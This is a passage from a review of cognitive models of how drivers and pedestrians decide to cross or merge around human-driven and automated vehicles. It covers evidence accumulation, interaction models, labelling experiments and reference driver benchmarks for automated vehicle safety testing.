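In the models described so far, the approaching car follows a fixed course, but real drivers and pedestrians respond to each other. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, modelled both the driver and the pedestrian, with accumulation as one part of a larger process.

Each simulated road user sees the other's position with some random error and keeps a running estimate of the other's position and speed. It then estimates whether the other intends to go first or second, based partly on how the other is moving and partly on what would be best for the other, including how the other would respond to its own next move.

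They use these probabilities to value each possible change in their own speed:

value of an action = sum over the other's behaviours of (probability of the behaviour × value of the action if it happens)

For example, suppose that starting to cross is worth 0.6 to a pedestrian if the car gives way and −0.9 if it does not. If the pedestrian thinks there is an 80% chance that the car will give way, starting to cross is worth 0.30. At 60%, it is worth 0. These values take into account the rest of the encounter. Progress raises them, and effort and delay lower them.

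The model does not act on these values immediately. For each action it keeps a running average, V, in which older values gradually fade:

new V = (1 − Δt/T) × old V + (Δt/T) × current value + noise

Here Δt is the length of one simulation step and T is a time constant. A road user changes speed only when the average for some action exceeds the average for doing nothing by a set threshold. The response is faster when the action's advantage is larger. Without noise, it comes after about 0.7T if an action suddenly becomes better than doing nothing by twice the threshold, and after about 2.4T if the action is better by only 1.1 times the threshold.

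Markkula and colleagues started with a simple version of the model and added parts, checking at each stage whether any plausible settings could produce five behaviours observed in real traffic. Later they also looked for the two peaks in crossing times.

| Version | What it could newly produce | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Looks half a second ahead | Pedestrians hesitate before a yielding car, and start crossing before it has stopped | The other three behaviours |
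| Also infers what the other will do | In some versions, pedestrians hesitate before a car that is not yielding | Drivers brake harder than necessary to let someone cross, or speed up to claim priority |
| Looks ahead over the whole encounter and infers how the other will respond | Both driver behaviours, though drivers speed up only slightly | Hesitation before a car that is not yielding |
| Also has noisy vision | That hesitation | Two peaks in crossing times |
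| Also filters what it sees and accumulates value | Two peaks in crossing times | |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead has no reason to brake harder than necessary, because the benefit comes later, when the pedestrian crosses sooner and the driver can move on. Noisy vision makes pedestrians hesitate because they may be hit if a car is closer than it looks, but lose only a little time if it is further away. On average, uncertainty therefore lowers the value of going ahead. Adding noise directly to the values did not cause hesitation, because it was as likely to make pedestrians speed up as slow down.

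Markkula and colleagues tested for the two peaks using the Leeds walking experiment, which had about 7,100 crossings in front of cars that either kept their speed or gave way. They did not fit the models to these data. Only versions with both filtering and accumulation predicted an early and a late group of crossings. In a new experiment, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in linked simulators, producing 1,279 usable encounters. The simplest of these versions correctly predicted how the starting gap and the presence of a zebra crossing would affect who went first.

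These tests are stronger than most in the field because the data came from experiments that were not used to set the parameters. They still involved some adjustment, because Markkula and colleagues discarded settings in which a simulated road user stopped and never moved again. They attribute this fault largely to the way the model accumulates value.

The failure without evidence accumulation is also specific to this model. Tian and colleagues' threshold model, and even their small neural network, produced two peaks for the same experiment's yielding trials, although neither keeps a running total of evidence. Markkula and colleagues accept that a different theory might explain the same behaviour equally well.

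Building such a model by hand takes a lot of work, and its drivers and pedestrians can handle only a few situations. One alternative is to start from a cognitive architecture, a general-purpose program that simulates human perception, memory and movement. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists predicting realistic errors, such as those caused by overload, among the strengths of these architectures. Their weaknesses include handwritten rules, simplified environments and limited continuous control. Markkula and colleagues argue that existing architectures provide few of the parts they needed, so using one would have made their model even more complicated.

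### The interaction model against a trajectory predictor

Neural networks that predict trajectories rely on the fewest assumptions about how people decide. During training, a program compares the predicted paths with recorded ones and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. With enough recordings, a network can learn to use cues that no researcher thought of including, and it can handle complicated scenes. The main objections are that its predictions are hard to explain and that it may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on. The second objection matters most for dangerous situations, which are rare in recordings.

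In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann and colleagues compared the interaction model with one of these networks, Trajectron++ (2020), and with logistic regression. They first had to make the interaction model about 10,000 times faster and find a way to apply it to curved roads.

They used three sets of gap acceptance data: the first left-turn experiment, a Leeds driving simulator experiment in which drivers crossed a road where another vehicle had priority, and drone recordings of real drivers entering German roundabouts.

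The scores for choices measured how reliably a model gave drivers who went a higher probability of going than drivers who waited. They also measured how many waiting drivers it could correctly identify without missing any driver who went. An automated vehicle with priority would need this second ability to keep its speed safely. The score for paths was the average distance between a driver's predicted and actual positions.

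Schumann and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. They also made one deliberately difficult split, in which the test data contained the shortest gaps drivers had accepted and the longest they had rejected. The table shows how often the interaction model did significantly better, about the same or significantly worse.

| Compared with | Prediction | Random tests: better / similar / worse | Difficult test: better / similar / worse |
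|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Choice | 1 / 5 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| Trajectron++ | Path | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Logistic regression | Choice | 1 / 5 / 2 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| Logistic regression | Path | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |

No model was clearly better at predicting ordinary choices. The interaction model outperformed logistic regression when drivers did something unusual, which supports the idea that psychological theory helps a model predict cases outside its training data. But the interaction model did not outperform Trajectron++ in those cases.

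The interaction model predicted whether and when each driver would go. Two copies of Trajectron++, one trained on drivers who went and the other on drivers who waited, then predicted the movements. The path results, which appear to clearly favour the interaction model, therefore compare Trajectron++ alone with Trajectron++ guided by a model of the decision.

At the roundabouts, Trajectron++ alone had an average path error of 1.43 m. Guidance from logistic regression, which predicts only the choice, reduced this to 1.33 m, and guidance from the interaction model reduced it to 1.08 m. Schumann and colleagues think that the predicted time of going helped to rule out implausible paths. This seems likely, since the interaction model was no better than logistic regression at predicting ordinary choices. But none of their scores measured timing directly, so how much it contributed is unknown.

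Some features of the test favoured the interaction model. Schumann and colleagues tried 16 versions of it and picked the best by their results on the same test data. They chose one version for paths and another for choices, whereas an automated vehicle would need both predictions to agree. They also gave every model only the positions and speeds of two vehicles at two moments. The interaction model can't use any other information, but Trajectron++ can use much more.

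However, Trajectron++ had the advantage of receiving each vehicle's position in two dimensions, while the interaction model received only distances along a path. Logistic regression did significantly better with two-dimensional positions in three of eight random comparisons outside the Leeds simulator data, so the extra information probably helped Trajectron++ too.

Both chosen versions assume that the vehicle with priority keeps its speed. Letting that vehicle respond made the predictions significantly worse in 22% of comparisons on the difficult test and better in 7%. This may still be consistent with the earlier finding that road users take each other's responses into account. In the left-turn data, for instance, the oncoming car never responded to the driver, so assuming a constant speed was correct.

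Markkula and colleagues see learned models as the natural next step for simulating traffic more generally, because hand-built models are approaching their limits. But they warn that training a network to match recorded paths does not guarantee that its simulated road users will interact as people do. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s who hesitates for half a second ends up only 0.65 m behind one who does not, a difference that hardly changes the average path error but can decide who goes first.

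### How much these comparisons can show

Among the eleven gap acceptance publications that Bontje and colleagues review, only the study by Tian and colleagues compares accumulation with a different kind of model. Schumann and colleagues used left-turn data, but they tested the broader interaction model, not the left-turn model of Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, and they did not test what accumulation itself contributed. None of the reviewed publications compares the overtaking models with a non-accumulation model.

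Studies of braking and steering provide more evidence. Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compare accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favour accumulation, one shows a partial improvement, and the study by Tian and colleagues favours the threshold. All five favourable results concern drivers' braking or steering, but only three come from fitting both kinds of model to the same data. Two of the five use the same dataset, and the other three share an author. In a 2026 model of how drivers avoid collisions, removing accumulation made the simulated drivers respond much faster than real ones.

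Even in these tasks, the best model depends on what researchers measure. A regression model was better than an accumulation model at predicting when drivers would brake. In simulated emergencies, an accumulation model avoided more collisions than conventional driver models, but it was no better at predicting whether people would brake or steer. In car following, an accumulation model reproduced the shape of drivers' speed changes well, but it had the smallest moment-to-moment errors only when drivers were approaching a stopped vehicle.

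Researchers tested an accumulation model on data they had not used to fit it in only ten of the 28 publications. Three of those ten are among the eleven publications on gap acceptance. They are the study by Pekkanen and colleagues, which tested transfer from button presses to walking, and the two left-turn experiments. Two more of the ten are about the interaction model. In the other 18 publications, a good fit may partly reflect the model's flexibility.

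Most of the fits also describe groups rather than individuals. Of the 21 publications that fitted an accumulation model to their own data, 14 used a pooled fit. Suppose that half of all pedestrians accept any gap over 4 seconds and the other half accept only gaps over 6 seconds. A pooled model could correctly predict that 50% of them will accept a 5-second gap, even though each pedestrian's decision is certain. An automated vehicle that has already recorded a pedestrian rejecting a similar gap should predict a probability much lower than 50% for that pedestrian.

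The publications are not independent either. Twenty-three share an author with the review, and Markkula co-authored others, which present the threshold model, the learned pedestrian model, the interaction model and the test against Trajectron++. Because the same researchers developed accumulation's competitors, the comparisons are less likely to have been set up to favour it. But a small group chose most of the models, measures and datasets. The headset experiment supplied data for both the accumulation model and the learned pedestrian model. The walking experiment supplied data for the transfer test by Pekkanen and colleagues, the threshold model and the interaction model.

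A useful next test would be to apply a fitted model to different people without changing its parameters. In a master's thesis on narrow passages, van Waveren (2026) showed two groups short videos of an oncoming vehicle approaching a stretch of road with room for only one car, and participants pressed a key to drive or wait. One group was 36 people in a laboratory, with an average age of 26, and the other was 175 people at home, with an average age of 54. Accumulation models generalised between the two datasets, even though the people at home used their own screens. The same type of model also described a related task, but only after van Waveren refitted it. The form of the model may therefore carry over to other manoeuvres even if its parameters do not.

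## Experiments and road observations comparing automated with human-driven vehicles

A model fitted to decisions in front of human-driven cars could fail in front of automated ones for two reasons. People may decide differently because they believe no human is driving, even if the vehicle moves in the same way. The vehicle may also move differently, for example by braking earlier, so that people see different evidence. The models take the vehicle's motion as an input, so different motion need not change their parameters, but a change caused by the belief alone would require at least one new parameter value.

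### Telling drivers what to expect

Experimenters isolate the effect of belief by giving different labels to vehicles that move identically. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) had 17 drivers stop at ten simulated junctions in each block of trials in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*. Cars passed at 50 km/h with only one gap wide enough to merge into, and merging would force the next car to brake. At half of the junctions, that car was labelled automated. The researchers told the drivers that automated cars were defensively programmed to avoid collisions, although all the cars drove identically. In one block, drivers could earn extra money by finishing within a time limit.

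| | Merged before a human-driven car | Merged before an automated car | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% | 0.7 |
| Time limit | 69.4% | 89.0% | 3.6 |

Trende and colleagues conclude that drivers in a hurry exploit the caution of automated cars (p = 0.002). That p-value comes from treating all 168 decisions as independent, but only 17 people made them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Without the time limit, drivers merged slightly less often in front of automated cars, but this difference could be chance (p is about 0.3 by the same calculation). Being told that the cars were cautious therefore did not make drivers bolder unless they were in a hurry.

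Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, used real cars on a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Eighteen men waited in their own cars while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which he would pull out in front of it, without actually pulling out. The same professional driver drove the Prius every time. In the "automated" runs, the car carried a dummy laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were less visible.

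Critical gaps were smaller in front of the "self-driving" car (p = 0.001). With 18 drivers, the reported test statistic implies that at most three had larger critical gaps in front of that car.

Before the last three automated runs, the drivers read a short text about the vehicle. Nine read that it drove very safely and could accurately predict what others would do. Their average critical gap in front of it fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds (p = 0.042), a reduction of about 14 m at 40 km/h. Eight others read that it could not always detect its surroundings, and their average hardly changed (6.72 to 6.54 seconds, p = 0.31). Several participants said they felt safe anyway because a driver in the car could take over.

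A significant change in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the text caused the difference. To test this, Soni and colleagues would have had to compare the two changes directly. The group with the positive text also started about 2 seconds higher, which left it more room to fall.

Soni and colleagues also report that drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" car before they had read anything, which would be an effect of the label alone. Two problems with the analysis make this finding less secure. The test value is 5.23, but 18 pairs of averages cannot produce a value above 3.72, so the test must have counted several runs by the same driver as separate pairs. The analysis also includes 69 gaps for the human-driven car, but 18 drivers with three runs each could have given only 54, so it must have included the practice run, which always came first and always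 used the human-driven version. If drivers accepted smaller gaps as they got used to the task, part of the difference is due to practice.

### Giving pedestrians no information

In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues left 24 participants to form their own expectations about a car they encountered as pedestrians. A passenger drove the car with a joystick while someone else sat in the driver's seat. Participants saw this person either paying attention, reading a newspaper, or sitting inattentively in a car with "self-driving" signs on the roof or on the bonnet and door. They also saw an ordinary car. Critical gaps and reported stress did not differ significantly between these conditions. About half of the participants thought the car had driven itself at least some of the time.

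Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017) reports critical gaps of 5.74 to 6.44 seconds in her thesis on the same experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*. Participants could not step onto the road, which may have made them less careful about the differences between vehicles. Yet 70% of those who noticed the signs said the signs had influenced them. Seven felt less safe or more doubtful, while three thought the situation was safe because the vehicle would always stop for them. If these two groups changed their critical gaps in opposite directions, the average could stay the same even though individual gaps changed considerably.

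Surveys of people who live where driverless cars operate may show the same mismatch between what people report and what they do. A resident may sincerely report being more careful around driverless cars and still step out at the same gap as they would for a human-driven car.

In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) showed 55 people 360-degree videos of a Volvo or a small automated shuttle approaching at 10 or 20 km/h. Each video stopped when the vehicle was 2 or 4 seconds away, and participants said whether they would cross. They said they would in 55.2% of trials with the Volvo and 54.6% of trials with the shuttle when it had no sign.

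In the regression, replacing the Volvo with the shuttle multiplied the odds of crossing by 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.26), while lengthening the gap by two seconds multiplied them by about 3.3. The shuttle therefore affected decisions no more than changing the gap by about half a second would have. This null result is more informative than a p-value alone because it bounds the error of a model that ignores vehicle type.

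Participants were also less willing to cross in front of slower vehicles at the same time-to-arrival. Slower vehicles are closer in that case, so this matches the effect of distance in the crossing models. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no significant interactions between the factors, so there was no sign that people weighed speed or time-to-arrival differently for the shuttle.

Only 32 of the 55 participants recognised the shuttle as automated. They intended to cross in 51.9% of trials, compared with 58.7% for the others. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that this group knew more about the limits of current automated vehicles. But both percentages include the trials with the Volvo. Without a significant interaction between recognition and vehicle type, the simpler reading is that these participants were more cautious in front of both vehicles. They also trusted automated vehicles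 more than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with a specific fear of the shuttle.

### Does prior information explain the mixed results?

Mohammad and colleagues, who found no effect of vehicle type on overtaking, suggest that the studies disagree because some told participants what automated vehicles would do. The results of the pedestrian experiments fit this explanation, as do Trende and colleagues' results for hurried drivers. Soni and colleagues' results fit it only partly, because their drivers' gaps seem to have been smaller even before the drivers read anything.

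Mohammad and colleagues also list the study by Reddy and colleagues among those that found no difference, but its published results are more complicated. In *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers' ...* (2022), Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah had 95 drivers give way at junctions in a simulator. The automated vehicles on the main road drove either aggressively or defensively, and drivers could recognise them in only some scenarios.

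When drivers could recognise the automated vehicles, they accepted significantly larger gaps in front of these vehicles in aggressive traffic than in defensive or mixed traffic. They did not do this in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. When they could not recognise the automated vehicles, critical gaps were smaller in aggressive traffic. The effect of labelling the vehicles in this experiment therefore depended on how they drove, and a study that averaged over the two driving styles could easily find no effect.

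Another explanation for the mixed results is that people take advantage of an automated vehicle when they expect it to deal with the consequences. Soni and colleagues found that after overtaking, drivers moved back into the lane closer in front of the "self-driving" car than the human-driven version, but their following and passing distances were about the same for both. After a driver moves back in, the car behind has to restore a safe distance, whereas a driver who is following or passing has to do so themselves. This explanation also fits the results for merging at a junction, and it could explain why drivers were no bolder when overtaking towards an oncoming automated vehicle, where a mistake could lead to a head-on collision.

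But a pedestrian who steps out also relies on the vehicle to brake, and the pedestrian experiments found no difference. Both experiments that gave explicit information involved drivers, and the two pedestrian experiments gave none, so the effect of information can't be separated from the effect of road user type. To separate them, a single experiment would have to vary the label, the information and the need for the vehicle to brake. On present evidence, expectation seems to matter more than the label alone, but prior instruction is only one source of expectation.

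### When automated vehicles move differently

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) varied the vehicle's driving style while keeping it automated throughout. Fifty drivers in virtual reality met an automated vehicle at junctions without traffic lights. In some trials, the vehicle decided whether to yield by responding to the driver's movements, using a neural network trained on encounters between two human drivers. In others, it always yielded or never did. The responsive vehicle caused less stress and hesitation than either the one that always yielded or the one that never did.

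Drivers may have done better with the responsive vehicle than with the one that always let them go because the "yielding" vehicle's behaviour was ambiguous. It slowed to a low, constant speed and drove on through the junction without stopping, so a driver watching it could not be sure that it was giving way.

In the crossing model of Pekkanen and colleagues, such a movement can cause hesitation even if automation itself has no effect. A car 10 m away and creeping forward at 2 m/s is 5 seconds from arriving. The short distance reduces the generalised time-to-arrival to 1.8 seconds and the drift to about 0.09, so the pedestrian gathers almost no evidence in favour of crossing. For a car that is also 5 seconds away but travelling at 50 km/h, the drift is 1.10. The model probably exaggerates this difference, since its distance term seems to work badly for cars that have nearly stopped, but the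 direction is right.

People may also infer intent from movements that the models treat only as distances and speeds. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues showed 22 people 15 vehicle trajectories, some of which broke the social conventions of driving. They conclude that pedestrians may use a vehicle's motion to infer its intent. If so, automated vehicles that brake in an unfamiliar way could mislead people even when the time-to-arrival is the same.

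Turning vehicles are particularly hard to interpret because they slow down for the turn whether or not they are giving way. In *Interaction at Intersections*, a dissertation with two video experiments and a field study, Harkin found that early and continuous braking by turning vehicles made pedestrians and cyclists more confident, while abrupt movements made them more cautious. The effects of automation in the video experiments were less consistent and depended on context. A model of these encounters would have to separate braking for the turn from braking for the pedestrian, but the crossing model's slowing term treats them alike.

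### What people do on public roads

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and most have just seen or heard about the vehicle's special features. Field studies with a hidden driver avoid this. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues describe one from 2016, in which Rothenbücher and colleagues hid the driver inside the seat of a car with visible sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. They filmed people who didn't know about the study as they encountered the car at a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout. The apparent absence of a driver did not significantly change how people interacted with the car, except when it made uncontrolled movements. People then hesitated or waited for it to move first.

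In Harkin's field study, which also used a hidden driver and unsuspecting road users, people paid more attention to a turning vehicle that seemed automated. They may have been gathering evidence for longer before crossing, or they may only have been looking at something unusual. If novelty explains the extra attention, the effect should fade as driverless cars become common.

A hidden driver can make a vehicle look automated, but its movements are still human, and real automated vehicles have driven differently. Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, points to YouTube videos of automated vehicles at unprotected left turns. Some pass up gaps that many drivers would consider safe, and others start to turn and then brake hard. Drivers behind or opposite see these latter vehicles appear to commit to the turn and then abandon it, which none of the left-turn models can represent.

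Videos like these show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because people upload the encounters that surprised them. Counting every encounter would show how often it occurs, but not why. Suppose that pedestrians at one crossing accept 30% of 4-second gaps and 80% of 6-second gaps, whether or not the approaching car is driverless. If three quarters of the gaps in front of driverless cars last 6 seconds and the rest last 4, pedestrians accept 68% of them overall. If only a quarter of the gaps in front of human-driven cars last 6 seconds and the rest last 4, they accept 43%. An observer who compared only these totals could wrongly conclude that pedestrians take advantage of driverless cars, when the difference comes entirely from the lengths of the gaps.

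A matched comparison needs human-driven cars at the same place and time of day, with similar distances, speeds and braking. Even then, it would estimate only the effect of knowing that the vehicle is automated. If automated cars brake earlier, matching for braking removes part of what makes people behave differently around them. A study should therefore report both the overall difference in people's behaviour and the difference in matched encounters.

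### Learning to exploit cautious vehicles

If an automated vehicle always avoids a collision, people have little to lose by going first. Trende and colleagues took this idea from Millard-Ball, who analyses a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. If people know that the vehicle will give way, they can go first every time. The prediction that they will do so depends on their learning how the vehicle behaves, which takes repeated encounters.

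Soni and colleagues found some sign of this within a single session. Drivers who followed the "self-driving" car before overtaking it left shorter headways in front of it when returning to their lane as they repeated the manoeuvre (r = −0.51, p = 0.005). Drivers who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend. The drivers who followed first may have been learning about automated cars, but people may also become bolder by repeating a manoeuvre on the same quiet road. A similar trend for the human-driven car would suggest that practice explains the change.

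Drivers also adapt to automated vehicles in ways other than exploiting them. Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles and the Implications on Traffic Efficiency*, concludes that drivers tend to imitate automated vehicles that they do not recognise as automated. When drivers do recognise the vehicles, their response depends on how much they trust them. They then accept smaller gaps with defensive vehicles and hold back with aggressive ones. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, over 90% of participants changed their behaviour significantly, but in different ways, so the average change is a poor predictor of how an individual driver will respond.

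Small changes in individual drivers' decisions can together increase traffic delays. Reddy put the measured gap acceptance into a traffic simulation of a T-junction where automated vehicles made up 75% of the traffic and drove less defensively. Allowing for the drivers' adaptation increased the predicted delay on the side road by up to 75%, because drivers were too wary of recognisable automated vehicles and waited longer to go.

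### Which part of the model a learned expectation would change

In the left-turn model, a belief that automated vehicles will brake if necessary could lower the critical gap or move the starting point closer to the decision to go. Either change makes drivers go more often, but they affect timing differently. The next table uses the parameters from the nudge experiment, with the car 80 m and 4.5 seconds away and the drift held at its initial value. In the middle column, the critical gap is 1.23 seconds shorter, which is the reduction Soni and colleagues measured after the positive text. In the last column, the starting point moves just far enough to give the same chance of going as in the middle column.

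| | No expectation | Lower critical gap | Starting point closer to going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −1.05 | −0.37 | −1.05 |
| Starting point | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Chance of going | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean decision time when going | 0.39 s | 0.62 s | 0.17 s |
| Mean decision time when waiting | 1.53 s | 2.06 s | 1.58 s |

A lower critical gap weakens the evidence for waiting, which slows both decisions to go and decisions to wait. A shifted starting point speeds up decisions to go and hardly affects decisions to wait. If an automated vehicle predicted the right number of turns but used the wrong mechanism, its prediction of when drivers pull out would be almost half a second too early or too late.

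If pedestrians expect automated vehicles to stop reliably once they start to brake, the model should represent this as a larger weight on slowing. Doubling this weight would raise the drift six seconds into the braking example from −0.03 to 0.26, so fewer people would wait for the car to come almost to a halt. It would not change responses to a car at constant speed. People could also learn how fast automated vehicles usually travel. In the crossing model, a car 5 seconds away at 40 km/h seems 0.75 seconds further off to a pedestrian who expects 40 km/h than to one who expects 50. Both predictions are testable because each expectation would change responses to only some vehicle movements.

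The interaction model of Markkula and colleagues represents such beliefs more directly, as the probability that the other road user will give way. In the earlier example, where crossing is worth 0.6 if the car yields and −0.9 if it does not, raising the probability from 60% to 95% raises the value of crossing from 0 to about 0.53. The same change in belief has a larger effect if going first is worth more, which could help explain why the drivers in Trende and colleagues' study used their information only under time pressure. It would not explain why they merged slightly less often in front of automated cars when they had plenty of time, but that difference may be due to chance.

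The experiments that found an effect of labels or information measured critical gaps or choices but not decision times, so their data cannot be used to distinguish between these mechanisms. The overtaking data of Mohammad and colleagues include decision times but give no reason to add a parameter for vehicle type.

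## Using the models in automated vehicles and in safety testing

In the experiments behind the crossing, left-turn and overtaking models, the approaching vehicle followed a programmed course. Using these models to choose an automated vehicle's speed is still only a proposal. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, already assesses its vehicles against an accumulation model of emergency responses.

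### Running the model from the other driver's viewpoint

Mohammad and colleagues outline how an automated vehicle could use an accumulation model on the road. The vehicle would calculate the distance and time-to-arrival from the human driver's viewpoint and feed both into the model. It would then adjust its behaviour to the predicted probability and timing of the driver's decision to go.

To see what this would involve for the left-turn model, suppose an automated vehicle travelling at a constant 14.5 m/s comes into a waiting driver's view 80 m (5.5 seconds) away. The table uses the parameters that Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues fitted, with the drift updated every half second.

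| Time since the vehicle came into view | Decided to go | Decided to wait | Undecided | Chance of still going, if the driver has not yet decided to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| 0.5 s | 40% | 1% | 59% | 15% |
| 1 s | 46% | 12% | 42% | 5% |

The vehicle needs the last column because it cannot tell whether a stationary driver has decided to wait or is still undecided. A driver who decides to go starts moving about 0.2 seconds later, which is the average non-decision time. If the driver has not moved after 1.2 seconds, the chance that they will turn in front of the vehicle has therefore fallen from about a half to about one in twenty.

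The vehicle would have to repeat the calculation for every speed it might choose, because its own motion changes the evidence. If it keeps its speed, the drift falls from −1.1 after one second to −2.3 after three. If it brakes at 4 m/s² as a precaution during those two seconds, the drift instead rises to 0.1, and an undecided driver becomes much more likely to turn in front of it.

Predicting when the driver will go also lets the vehicle brake more gently. Suppose the driver sets off after 2 seconds and needs 4 seconds to clear the junction. At constant speed, the vehicle would arrive half a second before the driver has cleared it. To avoid this, the vehicle needs to brake at 0.9 m/s² if it starts braking when the driver moves, or at 1.6 m/s² if it starts a second later.

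Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues describe combining cognitive models with planning programs as an open problem. Existing planning programs that predict people's responses use other kinds of human model. Researchers almost never compare those models' predictions with how people actually behave, and usually demonstrate the finished program in a few hand-picked situations.

An unchecked model can be badly wrong. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published driver model on 3,279 lane changes in fairly heavy motorway traffic. Even when the model was trained on a lane change and then tested in the same conditions, it crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. The paper proposes checking first which manoeuvre a model chooses, then its timing and margins. The left-turn and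 overtaking models could pass only part of this check, because they predict whether and when a driver goes but not the driver's path.

### Simulated road users

Developers can also use the models to simulate the people a vehicle meets in virtual tests. Bontje and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed reaction times in traffic simulations with evidence accumulation, which one car-following model already uses. For gap acceptance, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues have simulated drivers' responses to new manoeuvres but did not use the simulated drivers to test a vehicle's driving program.

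Accumulation models are useful for such tests because their noise makes simulated drivers vary between runs, whereas a simulated driver with a fixed critical gap and reaction time does the same thing every time. In the example above, about 3% of simulated drivers decide to go more than a second after the vehicle appears, when the vehicle has less room to brake. A thousand runs would include about 30 of these late turns without endangering anyone. Mohammad and colleagues make a similar case for simulating overtaking, where collecting real data can be too dangerous.

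However, the models are also least reliable for rare behaviour, because few observations constrain them there. In the crossing model, for example, some simulated pedestrians entered the road at short times-to-arrival, when almost no participants crossed. If a vehicle fails a test against such a pedestrian, the simulation may be at fault. A developer who then made the vehicle more cautious would slow it down to guard against something people hardly ever do.

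Simulated people also need to differ from one another. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) lists perceived risk, personal preferences and culture among the influences on how people drive. With pooled parameters, every run simulates the same average driver. The European research project BERTHA has developed driver models to represent these differences between drivers. According to CCAM's *BERTHA*, developers can now use the models in CARLA, the open-source simulator used in both Delft nudge experiments.

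The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that a simulated driver can follow a human-like path without responding to other vehicles. A gap acceptance model does respond to the approaching vehicle, but stops once it reaches a decision. A full simulation needs another model to move the person across the road and respond to anything that happens on the way.

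### Reference drivers for emergencies

A reference model replaces the automated vehicle and shows what a good human driver could have done in the same situation. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, examined two such models from UN Regulation 157, one of the rules for approving automated driving systems in Europe. Bontje and colleagues report that, in this study, a reference model with a fixed reaction time began to brake later than human drivers did in real near misses. Such a benchmark is too lenient because a vehicle can match it and still respond later than a person would. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding components that reflect how urgent the situation is.

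Evidence accumulation is one way to do this, because faster-growing evidence produces an earlier response. Bontje and colleagues describe a study by Engström and colleagues (2024) of real crashes and near misses, in which response times depended on how quickly surprising evidence built up. This supports accumulation indirectly, because Engström and colleagues fitted their accumulation model only to response times generated by a regression model.

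Waymo has worked on such benchmarks for several years. Waymo (2022) described a framework for predicting when an attentive, unimpaired driver would respond to an imminent crash. Its NIEON ("non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict") model focuses on this timing. The newer Reference Driver (ReD) model also predicts whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind ReD. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle will do, initially assuming it will follow the rules of the road. The driver also keeps checking whether its current plan will lead to outcomes it prefers, such as staying in its lane and avoiding a collision. Worse expected outcomes produce more surprise, which accumulates over time. When the total reaches a threshold,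 the driver drops the plan and looks for a better one.

In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front suddenly brakes. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react. The driver then takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, so the car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds.

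Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. They then applied it unchanged to a third, in which another car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. The model largely matched the human data there too, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the two conflicts used to adjust it.

A model that matches human drivers also reproduces their failures. In one simulator scenario, an oncoming car steered directly towards the participants, and most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of its simulations of this scenario, and in 51.6% when Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans. Whoever sets a benchmark has to decide which version of the model represents a competent driver. According to the 2023 survey, a less skilled driver may be too low a standard, while an overly careful one would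 make automated vehicles too hesitant.

Companies already use reference models. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its driving system avoids crashes, and *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) compared the system with NIEON in reconstructed fatal collisions. However, Waymo helped develop the benchmarks it uses to judge its own vehicles. It has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can check how demanding that benchmark is.

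If a driver turns left in front of an automated vehicle, ReD can indicate how a competent human in the vehicle's place would have responded. It does not predict gap acceptance, so it cannot indicate how likely the driver was to turn. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) likewise covers conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. In a virtual test, a gap acceptance model could determine whether and when a simulated driver turns, and a reference model could set the standard for the vehicle's response.

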